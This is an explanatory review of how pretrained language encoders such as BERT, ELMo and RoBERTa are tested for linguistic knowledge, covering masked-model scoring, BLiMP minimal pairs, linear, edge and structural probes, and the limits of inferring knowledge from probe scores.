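# Probing what pretrained language encoders know, across model sizes and training data, and the limits of the method

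## Language encoders and how their knowledge is tested

A language encoder is a neural network that reads a text and returns a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each small piece of it. Its developers first train it on a large collection of raw text, the corpus, in a stage called pretraining. Other people then use the vectors to build search engines, classifiers and similar tools. The corpus has no grammatical annotation, such as labels marking the verbs or the subject of each clause. From about 2018, researchers nevertheless found that they could predict much of this information from the vectors alone. A field of research grew up around what such networks know about language and how to test it.

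### From a sentence to vectors

Before an encoder processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units of the encoder's fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into pieces. BERT, the encoder that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. In the version that distinguishes capital letters, the vocabulary does not include *souvenir*, so the tokenizer splits the word into *so*, *uven* and *ir*. If the other four words in *The traveler lost the souvenir* stay whole, the sentence becomes seven tokens, and BERT adds one marker at the start and another at the end.

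Each token then receives a starting vector. In *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), this is the sum of three vectors, which represent the token, its position and the text segment it belongs to. At this point the vector for *lost* contains no information about the traveler or the souvenir. To add this context, each layer updates every token's vector separately. It gives every token in the sentence a weight, mixes their vectors according to those weights, applies some further arithmetic and passes the result to the next layer. This weighting mechanism is called self-attention, and networks built around it are called transformers. For *lost*, the weights on *traveler* and *souvenir* might be large. After several layers the vector for *lost* in this sentence differs from the vector for *lost* in *the lost traveler*, although both began from the same vocabulary entry.

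A token's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so the seven tokens of the example yield 64,512 numbers. To represent a longer unit, such as the whole word *souvenir* or a phrase, researchers combine the vectors of its tokens, for instance by averaging them.

Pretraining determines how the layers compute all this. Devlin and colleagues pick 15% of the tokens in each text at random, hide most of them, and train the network to predict the originals from what remains. Suppose the hidden word is *lost*, between *The traveler* and *the souvenir*. The network uses its last vector at the gap to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, perhaps 20% for *bought* and 5% for *lost*. Training then changes the network's parameters, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it, so that *lost* would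 have scored slightly higher. Devlin and colleagues replace only 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker, because the marker never appears when people use the model later. They replace another 10% with a random word and leave the remaining 10% unchanged.

Grammar can help a network predict missing words. If *are* is hidden in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the network predicts it better if its vectors encode that *keys*, not *cabinet*, governs the verb. It may also do better by a cruder method, such as choosing a plural verb whenever the sentence opens with a plural noun, so accurate predictions alone don't show which method it uses.

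A decoder, such as a model in the GPT series, is instead trained to predict each token from the preceding ones, so its vector for *lost* can depend on *The traveler* but not on any later token. For *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with nearly the same recipe. The models in each pair differed only in the direction of attention and the training task. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generating text.

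In 2026 the strongest general models, including those behind chat assistants, are decoders, but encoders still do much of the work that produces a label or a ranking. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) lists their uses as classification, recognizing names, re-ranking search results and producing vectors for retrieval. New encoders are also still being trained, and *Beyond IceBERT* (Einarsson, 2026) presents Icelandic ones with up to a billion parameters.

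### The models behind the early results

Four models account for most of the early work on what encoders know.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per vector | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 93.6 million | 2, plus an input layer | 1,024 | about 30 million sentences |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 12 | 768 | 3.3 billion words (16 GB) |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 24 | 1,024 | the same |
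| RoBERTa-base | about 125 million | 12 | 768 | over 160 GB |

Unlike the other encoders here, ELMo is built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time while keeping a running state. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo before transformers became dominant. One LSTM predicts the next word from left to right, another predicts the previous word from right to left, and ELMo concatenates their vectors. Each token's representation therefore depends on the whole sentence, but ELMo doesn't combine the two directions inside the network, as BERT does, and its training uses no masking. The parameter count in the table comes from *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023).

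Both BERT models were trained on the same 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. As a second task, they learned to tell whether one stretch of text followed another in the original document.

RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), from Facebook, keeps BERT's architecture but changes the training. Liu and colleagues added 76 GB of news, 38 GB of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 31 GB of story-like web text to BERT's original 16 GB. They also dropped BERT's second training task, drew new masks each time the model saw a text, processed more text per training step, and enlarged the vocabulary to 50,000 entries, which accounts for the base model's extra 15 million parameters. When RoBERTa-base beats BERT-base on a grammar test, any of these changes could be responsible. Even the effect of the added text is ambiguous because, as Liu and colleagues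 point out, it increased both the size and the variety of the corpus.

### Reading the vectors, or comparing sentences

Researchers have tested these models for linguistic knowledge in two main ways. One is to test whether a small classifier, called a probe, can be trained to predict a linguistic property from the model's vectors. The other is to examine the model's own predictions. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, calls the second kind of study behavioural and adds a third, in which researchers alter a model's internal states and observe how its output changes.

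A probe may predict something as simple as a word's part of speech. A harder target is the dependency tree, which shows which word depends on which. Each word has one link to the word it depends on, called its head, except the root, which has no head and is usually the main verb. In the five-word sentence *The traveler lost the souvenir*, the root is *lost*. Four links connect *traveler* to *lost* as its subject, *souvenir* to *lost* as its object, and each *the* to its noun.

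Distance in the tree can differ from distance in the sentence. *Lost* and the second *the* are adjacent in the sentence, but the path between them in the tree runs through *souvenir* and has two links. *Lost* and *souvenir* are two places apart in the sentence but directly linked in the tree. English agreement follows the tree. In *The farmer near the parents smiles*, an example that Millière quotes from an earlier experiment, the verb agrees with *farmer*, to which it is directly linked, and not with the plural noun beside it. If a classifier can recover such links from an encoder's vectors, that suggests the vectors hold something about sentence structure beyond word order. The strength of this evidence depends on what the classifier could have learned by itself.

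The behavioural method avoids training a classifier. Its usual material is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small edit, of which only one is grammatical:

- *The cats annoy Tim.*
- *The cats annoys Tim.*

A model passes if it gives the first sentence the higher score. Millière advises against asking a chat model which sentence is correct, because the question also tests whether the model can handle the notion of grammaticality and put an answer into words. Studies that asked outright have probably underrated what models can do. Some linguists also object to comparing scores, arguing that people judge a sentence on its own rather than against another. Millière grants that the two tasks differ but replies that the comparison still shows whether a model is sensitive to the contrast, which seems enough for the purpose.

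The standard collection of such pairs is BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs each, grouped under 12 headings. Some headings are familiar from school grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb. Subtler ones include quantifiers (*No boy knew fewer than six guys* against *No boy knew at most six guys*) and "islands", parts of a sentence out of which a question word cannot move (*Which bikes is John fixing?* against *Which is John fixing bikes?*). A program generated all the sentences from templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 items.

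To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues showed five pairs from each set to twenty people. The majority's choice matched the label 96.4% of the time and a single person's choice matched it 88.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for their implausible meanings and lack of structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged the implausible meanings (their example is *Sam ran around some glaciers*) and argued that they do little harm, since both sentences in a pair are equally odd. This answers the criticism about meaning but not the one about variety, because a thousand pairs from one template test a rule in a narrow range of settings. BLiMP is still used, for instance in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*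 (2026).

### How a masked model scores a sentence

A decoder scores a sentence as a by-product of its normal work: it gives each word a probability given the words before it, and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. An encoder has no such number to offer. The usual substitute comes from Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*. Hide the first token, note the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true one, put it back, hide the second, and so on to the end. Then add up the logarithms:

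score = log P(token 1 | all the others) + log P(token 2 | all the others) + …

The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks, so the better sentence is the one whose score is closer to zero. The calculation for the pair about the cats might run as follows, using invented figures and counting each word as a single token.

| Hidden word | *The cats annoy Tim* | *The cats annoys Tim* |
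|---|---|---|
| *The* | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| *cats* | −4.1 | −6.3 |
| *annoy* / *annoys* | −5.2 | −8.9 |
| *Tim* | −7.0 | −7.1 |
| Sum | −17.2 | −23.3 |

The first sentence scores higher, so the model gets the pair right. Part of the difference comes from *cats*, even though the word appears in both sentences. When *cats* is hidden, *annoys* makes a plural noun less likely, so the agreement error lowers the second sentence's score at both the noun and the verb.

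The sum of an encoder's log probabilities measures how well each word fits the rest of the sentence, not how probable the whole sentence is. Salazar and colleagues illustrate the difference with *San Francisco*. GPT-2, a decoder, gives *San* a log probability of −7.749, since almost any word could come first, and then gives *Francisco* −0.944, for a total of −8.693. RoBERTa-large predicts each word from the other and gives them −0.006 and −1.000, for a total of −1.006. Fit is close to what one wants to measure with minimal pairs. In Salazar and colleagues' example *The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have resembled those photographs*, GPT-2 scored the version with *has* higher, while BERT scored the correct version higher. They suggest that BERT benefits from also using the words after the verb.

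On BLiMP as a whole, Salazar and colleagues found that BERT-base scored 84.2% and BERT-large 84.8%, compared with 82.6% for a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. Scores varied widely across grammatical phenomena. BERT-large scored 97.2% on agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its noun, matching individual people, but only 72.8% on quantifiers, where people score 86.6%.

The method inflates the scores of words that are split into several pieces. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) show this in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* with the sentence *The traveler lost the souvenir*, where *souvenir* is split into *so*, *uven* and *ir*. When only *so* is hidden, the other two pieces make it easy to predict. The paper's solution is to hide the later pieces of the same word along with the target.

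| Model | Original method | Later pieces hidden too | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| BERT-large | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 |

The changes in these BLiMP scores from Kauf and Ivanova are small, but so are the differences between models. BERT-large leads BERT-base by 0.6 points under the original method and by 0.3 under the corrected one, but trails it by half a point when the whole word is hidden. Which of the two models appears to have the better grammar therefore depends on the masking method.

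Minimal pairs and probes can also disagree about a model. A probe might recover a subject's number from the model's vectors even if the model doesn't use that information when it predicts the verb. Conversely, a model might pick the right sentence because of some regularity in the templates that has little to do with the rule being tested. It is therefore unclear when one can say that encoders know a property of language. It is also unclear which encoders such a claim would cover, since three of the four models in the first table have between 94 and 125 million parameters and all four learned from English. Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020), in *Which \*BERT?*, were already urging that probing studies look at the pretraining data as well as at the models.

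## What a probing classifier is and what its score is taken to show

A probe, or probing classifier, is trained on an encoder's vectors, and its score depends on many choices. Belinkov (2021) gives each choice a symbol in *Probing Classifiers*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| f | the original model, which maps an input x to an output y | BERT-base, which maps a text with hidden tokens to guesses at those tokens |
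| D_O | the original dataset, from which f learned | books and English Wikipedia |
| f_l(x) | the representation of x at layer l of f | the 768 numbers for *lost* at layer 7 |
| z | the property of interest | part of speech |
| g | the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a prediction of z | a linear classifier |
| D_P | the probing dataset, which pairs texts with the correct z | newspaper sentences with a tag on every word |
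| PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) | the probe's performance | the share of tags it gets right |

The experimenter runs the annotated sentences through f and stores the representations. The parameters of f stay frozen, so training the probe doesn't change BERT. The experimenter then trains the probe, g, on one part of the probing dataset and scores it on sentences outside that part. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the probe as a family of functions, such as all linear classifiers of a certain size, from which training picks the one that fits best.

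The performance measure has four arguments, but a statement like "BERT scores 97% on part of speech" includes only one of them, the model f. A different probe or a different set of annotated sentences could change the score without any change to BERT.

### A linear probe for part of speech

One of the simplest probes in use gives each word a tag such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define it for a set of 45 tags. If h is a word's representation, then

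tag probabilities = softmax(A h + b)

The matrix A has one row for each tag. To score a tag, the probe multiplies each number in its row by the corresponding number in h, sums the products and adds a constant from b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose there were only three tags and *lost* scored 4 as a verb, 2 as a noun and 1 as a determiner. The probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the probe would predict "verb". Training adjusts A and b to make the correct tags in the training sentences more probable.

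Hewitt and Liang applied this probe to ELMo, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, so A and b together contain 46,125 adjustable numbers. They also tried probes with an intermediate layer of 1,000 units, which raises the count to over a million. These probes can learn patterns that a linear one can't. If a word were a noun exactly when the first two numbers in its vector had the same sign, no weighted sum of those numbers would separate nouns from other words, but a probe with the intermediate layer could learn the rule.

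Researchers have disagreed about whether probes should be restricted to linear classifiers. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, chose a linear probe because they wanted to know what can be extracted easily. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, built training sets of 100,000 sentences per task, large enough to train bigger probes, in case the vectors encode some properties non-linearly.

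### Edge probing

Part of speech belongs to a single word, but much of grammar concerns relations between stretches of text. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) puts eight kinds of annotation into a common format, in which a label applies to one or two spans of a sentence. In *Atmosphere is always fun*, the pair of spans *Atmosphere* and *fun* has the label "nominal subject". Other tasks concern a phrase's role in relation to a verb, or whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The method is called "edge probing" because it treats each label as an edge, or link, in a graph.

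The same probe design handles all eight tasks:

1. It mixes the layers. Each token's vector becomes a weighted sum of its vectors at the different layers, with weights that the probe learns separately for each task.
2. It shrinks the result to 256 numbers, using one learned matrix for the first span and another for the second.
3. It pools each span into one vector. The probe learns to score the tokens in the span, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the weighted vectors.
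4. It joins the two span vectors, passes them through a two-layer network and computes a separate probability for every possible label.

For *eat* and *strawberry ice cream*, the probe should answer yes to the label that marks the thing eaten and no to all the other roles. Tasks where several labels can hold at once require a separate decision for each label. In *It endorsed the White House strategy*, for example, the annotation records that the endorser was aware of the act and still existed afterwards. Tenney and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the probe's yes answers that are right and the share of the true labels it finds.

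The probe has no access to tokens outside the spans. Whether a phrase is the subject of a verb usually depends on the whole sentence, so the probe needs span vectors that already contain information about the rest of the sentence. To measure how much the encoder's processing of context contributes, Tenney and colleagues train the same probe on vectors that depend on each word alone and compare the scores.

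The probe receives the correct spans, so a high score means that it can name the relation between two given spans, but it may be unable to find the relation without them. Because of the mixing step, the score describes a blend of layers, not f_l(x) at any one layer.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, wanted to recover whole dependency trees. They start from the fact that distances determine a tree. If one knows how many links separate each pair of words, then the pairs at distance 1 are the links. Their hypothesis is that an encoder's vectors contain these distances in a geometric form, which a single matrix B can bring out:

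d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

In words, subtract one word's vector from the other's, multiply the difference by B, square each of the resulting numbers and add them up. The matrix is needed because the vectors also encode much besides syntax, so their raw distances have no reason to match the tree. Training looks for the B that minimises

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) × Σ over word pairs of | tree distance − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

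where n is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

Hewitt and Manning square the distance because that worked better in practice, and they leave the reason open. One possible reason is that squared distances can match the distances in any tree exactly, given enough dimensions. In *The traveler lost the souvenir*, if *lost* is at the origin and each link is a step of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, the path from the first *the* to the second has four links. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between them is 4, the same as the tree distance, while the ordinary distance is 2. Ordinary distances can't match the tree even for a word with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 away from the head and 2 away from the other two, so every pair would have to be on opposite sides of the head, which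 is impossible with three points.

For a new sentence, the probe computes a squared distance between every pair of words. An algorithm then finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It can go through the pairs from nearest to farthest, linking each pair unless the link would close a loop. Here are the five nearest pairs in the example sentence, with invented predictions. The predictions for the other five pairs are all above 2.

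| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The* (first) – *traveler* | 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| *the* (second) – *souvenir* | 1 | 1.1 | yes |
| *lost* – *the* (second) | 2 | 1.2 | yes |
| *traveler* – *lost* | 1 | 1.3 | yes |
| *lost* – *souvenir* | 1 | 1.6 | no, it would close a loop |

The probe has recovered three of the true tree's four links, so its undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is 75%. "Undirected" means the score doesn't depend on which of the two linked words is the head, and "unlabelled" means it doesn't depend on the type of relation. Hewitt and Manning also leave punctuation out of the score.

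All four accepted links join neighbouring words, so linking each word to the next, without an encoder, would also score 75%. For this reason, Hewitt and Manning report the score of such a chain (48.9% on their newspaper sentences) alongside those of ELMo and BERT. To find the direction of the links, they train a second matrix, under which the squared length of a word's transformed vector should equal its depth in the tree. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

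The structural probe is linear but not especially small. For BERT-base, a square B has 768 × 768, or 589,824, entries. The test is strict because it restricts how these entries may combine, since one matrix has to produce the right distances for every pair of words in every sentence. Hewitt and Manning say that a deep network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly parse better. But that network's success would tell us less about how the vectors encode the tree.

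### How the method spread, 2015–2019

Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight probed the internal states of a translation system for the syntax it had learned. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) tested vectors of whole sentences for length, word content and word order. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) probed small networks that did arithmetic. In 2018 Conneau and colleagues released ten tasks for sentence vectors, covering properties such as the tense of the main verb. By 2019 ELMo and BERT were available, and researchers turned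 to their vectors for words in context. Tenney and colleagues introduced edge probing, Liu, Gardner and colleagues ran seventeen tasks on ELMo, BERT and an early GPT model, and Hewitt and Manning looked for whole syntax trees. According to Belinkov, these studies were all motivated by the opacity of the vectors, since good results in translation or text classification did not show which properties of language the vectors captured.

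### From a score to knowledge

Suppose a probe recovers most dependency links from BERT's vectors. To get from there to the claim that language encoders know about dependency structure, one needs five premises:

1. The probe predicts the property well on new sentences.
2. Its success is due to the encoder and not to the probe.
3. The property is present in the representations in an organised, extractable form.
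4. The encoder uses the property when it makes its own predictions.
5. The encoders tested stand for encoders in general.

Someone who accepts only some of these can still draw a weaker conclusion.

| Premises accepted | What follows about dependency links |
|---|---|
| 1 | With this probe and these annotated sentences, one can predict the links from BERT's vectors. |
| 1 and 2 | BERT's vectors supply something that helps to predict the links, beyond what the probe learned by itself. |
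| 1 to 3 | BERT's vectors are arranged so that the links are easy to recover. |
| 1 to 4 | BERT relies on the links when it predicts words. |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Encoders in general make the links easy to recover, whether or not they rely on them. |
| 1 to 5 | Encoders in general have and use information about the links, which is a reasonable sense of "know". |

The weaker conclusions have their uses. An engineer who wants to build a parser on top of BERT may need only the first.

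A probe can score well even if the encoder has done nothing of interest. If the encoder's vectors merely spelled out the sentence, a large enough probe with enough training examples could learn to parse it, because, as Hewitt and Liang point out, such a probe can learn any task from an encoding that loses no information. Premise 2 rules this out, and researchers test that premise by running the same probe on an untrained encoder or by giving the probe arbitrary labels to memorise.

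*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes the distinction between finding a property and learning the task. It defines probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation reduces one's uncertainty about the property. On this definition the two are the same, and researchers should always use the best probe they can find. But the definition also has the awkward consequence that, under a mild assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the links as the plain text does. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar that the sentence lacked, and the assumption ensures that BERT doesn't lose any. To credit BERT with anything more than the text, one has to look at the form the information takes, which makes premise 3 hard to avoid.

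Even information that is easy to extract may be a by-product of how a representation is computed. Adi and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors and trained a probe to sort sentences into eight bands of length. Its accuracy was between 45% and 65%, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common band, and fell only slightly when they replaced the words with random ones. Their main explanation is that the numbers in word vectors are spread roughly around zero, so the more vectors one averages, the more they cancel out and the shorter the resulting vector becomes. The probe could infer sentence length from this, although averaging is not designed to record sentence length and makes no use of it.

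Whether an encoder must use information in order to know or represent something is partly a philosophical question. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with theories on which representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. If carrying information were enough, premise 4 would be unnecessary. Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require that a pattern of activity carry information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* adopts closely related conditions. The stricter view seems better suited to claims about what an encoder knows, since an average of word vectors can carry information about a sentence's length but can hardly be said to know it.

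Empirical evidence also supports keeping premise 4 separate. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 language models and found that their scores on syntactic probes did not predict their overall performance on BLiMP. A comparison across models can't settle whether any one model uses the structure a probe finds, but this result is evidence against substituting probe scores for tests of behaviour.

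Premise 5 concerns sampling. Liu, Gardner and colleagues studied publicly available models, which differed in architecture, training task and training text all at once, and left a controlled comparison to later work. Belinkov therefore warns against generalizing from particular trained models to a type of network.

Low scores need a separate argument because, according to Liu, Gardner and colleagues, a probe may fail either because the vectors lack the information or because the probe is too weak to extract it. An encoder could in principle use a property in a form that a linear probe can't detect, which would make premise 4 true and premise 1 false. Adi and colleagues partly allow for this in their basic assumption that if no classifier can learn a property from the vectors, the property is not encoded in them, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

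### Quality, readability and extractability

Early papers seldom separated these steps. Belinkov lists the terms they used for a successful probe and observes that these often appear without a precise definition. In a 2017 study of translation systems, Belinkov and colleagues had treated classifier quality as a proxy for representation quality. "Quality" can mean little more than premise 1, that one set of vectors scores higher than another. Conneau and colleagues went further when they wrote that a successful probe for tense shows that the encoder "is storing readable tense information". They attributed the success to the encoder and described the form of the information, which assumes premises 2 and 3.

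Ettinger and colleagues used the more careful term "extractability" in 2016, but the term is incomplete unless one specifies the probe that does the extracting. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the structural probe, explains that a probe can show only whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a way that this particular probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

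Hupkes and colleagues made the boldest inference, that a probe's accurate prediction of a quantity from a network's internal states indicates that the network computes it. Their networks read expressions such as *(ten minus (five plus three))* one symbol at a time and had to produce the answer, here 2. A network might keep a running total for the whole expression, which is 2 after *three*, or work out the inner bracket first, which gives 8 at the same point. For linear probes trained on the best network's internal states, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the running total, compared with 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket results.

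This is stronger evidence than a single high score, because the two strategies predict different probe results and the actual results fit one of them better. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy, but noted a poor match for expressions whose brackets nest to the right. The probes show only that the running total can be recovered from the internal states. Testing whether the network depends on it would require changing the encoded total and checking whether the answer changes too.

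## What probes found in BERT-sized encoders and what they did not find

In 2019 and 2020, researchers trained probes for dozens of linguistic properties on ELMo, BERT and similar encoders. The probes recovered some properties from the encoders' vectors and not others, but a high probe score doesn't establish that an encoder knows a property. Each result applies only to a particular probe, dataset and encoder. Whether a property counts as recovered also depends on the baseline. A score of 80% is impressive if vectors that ignore context give 50%, but not if they give 79%.

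### Grammar from single vectors

In a 2019 study of seventeen tasks, Liu and colleagues compared their linear probe's scores with those of the same probe on static word vectors and those of the best system previously built for each task without a pretrained encoder. The table gives some of their results for BERT-large, each from the best-scoring layer.

| Task | Static vectors | BERT-large | Best earlier system |
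|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (newspaper text) | 90.5 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| Supertags | 71.6 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| Function of a preposition | 51.5 | 90.1 | 78.3 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 53.2 | 84.4 | 91.4 |
| Grammatical errors | 14.9 | 46.5 | 39.8 |
| Conjuncts | 10.5 | 47.8 | not given |

A supertag is a detailed label for how a word combines with its neighbours, for instance that a verb needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. Once every word has its supertag, few parses of the sentence remain, so it is striking that a linear classifier, given one word's vector at a time, comes within half a point of a purpose-built system. For grammatical errors, the score of 46.5 is low in absolute terms but higher than that of any earlier system, so how good it looks depends heavily on the standard of comparison.

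Liu and colleagues list identifying conjuncts, names and grammatical errors among the probe's failures. Conjuncts are the expressions that a word like *and* joins, such as *apples* and *very ripe pears* in *She bought apples and very ripe pears*.

Another of their tests concerns phrases nested inside larger phrases. In *The traveler lost the souvenir*, the word *souvenir* belongs to the noun phrase *the souvenir*, which is inside the verb phrase *lost the souvenir*, which is inside the whole sentence. The probe predicts each of these three types from the vector for *souvenir* alone. With BERT-large, it is right 96.1% of the time for the innermost phrase, 82.8% for the next and 67.9% for the third. With static vectors, accuracy falls faster, from 81.8% to 54.0% and 41.2%. BERT-large therefore adds more at the third level (27 points) than at the first (14 points), even though the probe is less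 accurate there. The drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence of a boundary above the second level.

### What context adds

Tenney and colleagues compared contextual vectors with context-free ones in every edge-probing task. The next table gives their F1 scores for BERT-base. The last column, calculated from those scores, is the share of the gap between the context-free score and 100 that context closes.

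| Task | Context-free | BERT-base | Gain | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.4 | 96.7 | 8.3 | 72% |
| Type of phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 | 18.3 | 58% |
| Dependency relation | 80.1 | 95.1 | 15.0 | 75% |
| Type of named entity | 90.9 | 96.2 | 5.3 | 58% |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 75.4 | 91.3 | 15.9 | 65% |
| Coreference (same person or thing?) | 74.9 | 90.2 | 15.3 | 61% |
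| Proto-roles, newspaper text | 79.2 | 86.1 | 6.9 | 33% |
| Proto-roles, web text | 81.7 | 83.8 | 2.1 | 11% |
| Real-world relation | 57.4 | 82.0 | 24.6 | 58% |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 54.3 | 54.9 | 0.6 | 1% |

Proto-roles are properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it was aware of the event. The ambiguous pronouns come from sentences like *Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy*, where *they* could grammatically refer to either group and readers have to use the meaning to tell which. BERT-base shows no measurable gain on these pronouns. BERT-large reaches 61.4, but with a margin of error of about 6 points.

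Tenney and colleagues conclude that context improves the vectors mainly for syntax and much less for meaning. The results on semantic roles support this, since BERT-base gains 18.7 points on roles that follow the syntax closely, such as the doer of an action, but 9.5 on looser roles, such as purpose or cause. Coreference fits the conclusion less well, because BERT-base gains about as much on it as on dependency relations. ELMo, however, gains only 8.7 points on coreference.

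Real-world relations, such as cause and effect, show the largest gain, even though the task's designers meant it to require reasoning about meaning. Tenney and colleagues attribute much of this gain to key words. In *The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure*, the word *caused* is almost enough to identify the relation, but a context-free probe is not given that word. When they gave that probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it closed more than 70% of the gap with ELMo.

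Much of the syntactic information also comes from nearby words. A probe that combined each word's context-free ELMo vector with those of the two words on either side closed 79% of the gap to the full ELMo, averaged over tasks, and matched it at identifying phrase types. The full encoder was better at relating distant words. Its score for dependency relations was only 7 points lower for words separated by eight others than for adjacent words, while the scores of the narrow-window probes fell rapidly with distance.

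### Whole trees

Unlike these probes, the structural probe has to find the linked words itself. Hewitt and Manning recovered 79.8% of the links from layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% from layer 15 of BERT-large. ELMo's context-free input vectors gave 26.8%, while simply linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. The best baseline passed ELMo's input vectors through an untrained LSTM and reached 59.8%, and its trees were mostly chains of neighbouring words with a few simple corrections. At least 20 points of the probe's score on BERT therefore come from what BERT learned in training.

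They also limited the number of dimensions in the probe's output. The score stopped rising beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, so the information about tree distances that this probe can use occupies a small part of the 768 or 1,024 dimensions of the original vectors.

Hewitt and Manning describe these results as evidence that the vectors encode entire syntax trees, which is only approximately true. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, and at 82.5% accuracy about three would be wrong.

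### Negation, reversed roles and two-word phrases

BERT's best-known failure is on negation. It comes from tests that Ettinger published in 2020, as described by Li (2022) in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*. Ettinger took sentences from three experiments on the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity that usually follows a word that doesn't fit its context. In these experiments the N400 did not appear after words that people would rarely have chosen themselves, so the sentences were hard cases for quick, automatic processing. BERT did reasonably well on the sentences that needed common sense. It was less sensitive than people to swaps in who did what to whom, and it failed completely on negation. Asked to complete *A robin is not a …*, it still favoured words for the category that robins belong to.

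Like the low scores on quantifiers in BLiMP, this result concerns BERT's predictions, not its vectors. A probe could presumably learn to detect *not* in a sentence easily. The prompt is also odd for a model trained to fill gaps in ordinary text, because thousands of words would complete it truthfully and none is especially likely, whereas *bird* is strongly associated with *robin*. Still, if a model ranked *bird* first, the negation had not overridden that association.

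Yu and Ettinger, also in 2020, found a failure that does concern the vectors. According to Li, they tested whether vectors for two-word phrases show which phrases have nearly the same meaning. For example, *adult female* means nearly the same as *female adult*, but *law school* doesn't mean the same as *school law*. A probe can't succeed on such pairs by counting shared words, because both phrases contain the same words. Several transformer models did poorly, which suggests that their phrase vectors reflected which words were present much more than how the words combined.

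### What a low score can mean

To find out whether ELMo or the linear probe caused some of the weak results, Liu and colleagues tried two stronger probes of nearly equal size. One was a network with an extra layer, which still received only one word's vector. The other was a small LSTM that read the sentence's vectors in order, so it could combine information from several words.

For grammatical errors, the score rose from 29.4 with the linear probe to 47.5 with the extra layer and 48.9 with the LSTM. Since the LSTM's access to other words hardly helped, the information was already in each vector, but in a form that a linear probe could not use. For the third level of nested phrases, the same three probes scored 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0. Liu and colleagues infer from the LSTM's larger advantage here that the encoder had not captured the necessary information. This seems too strong, because the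 extra layer alone provided about two thirds of the LSTM's improvement, so part of the shortfall again came from the linear probe. The LSTM may also have gathered information that ELMo had stored in the vectors of other words.

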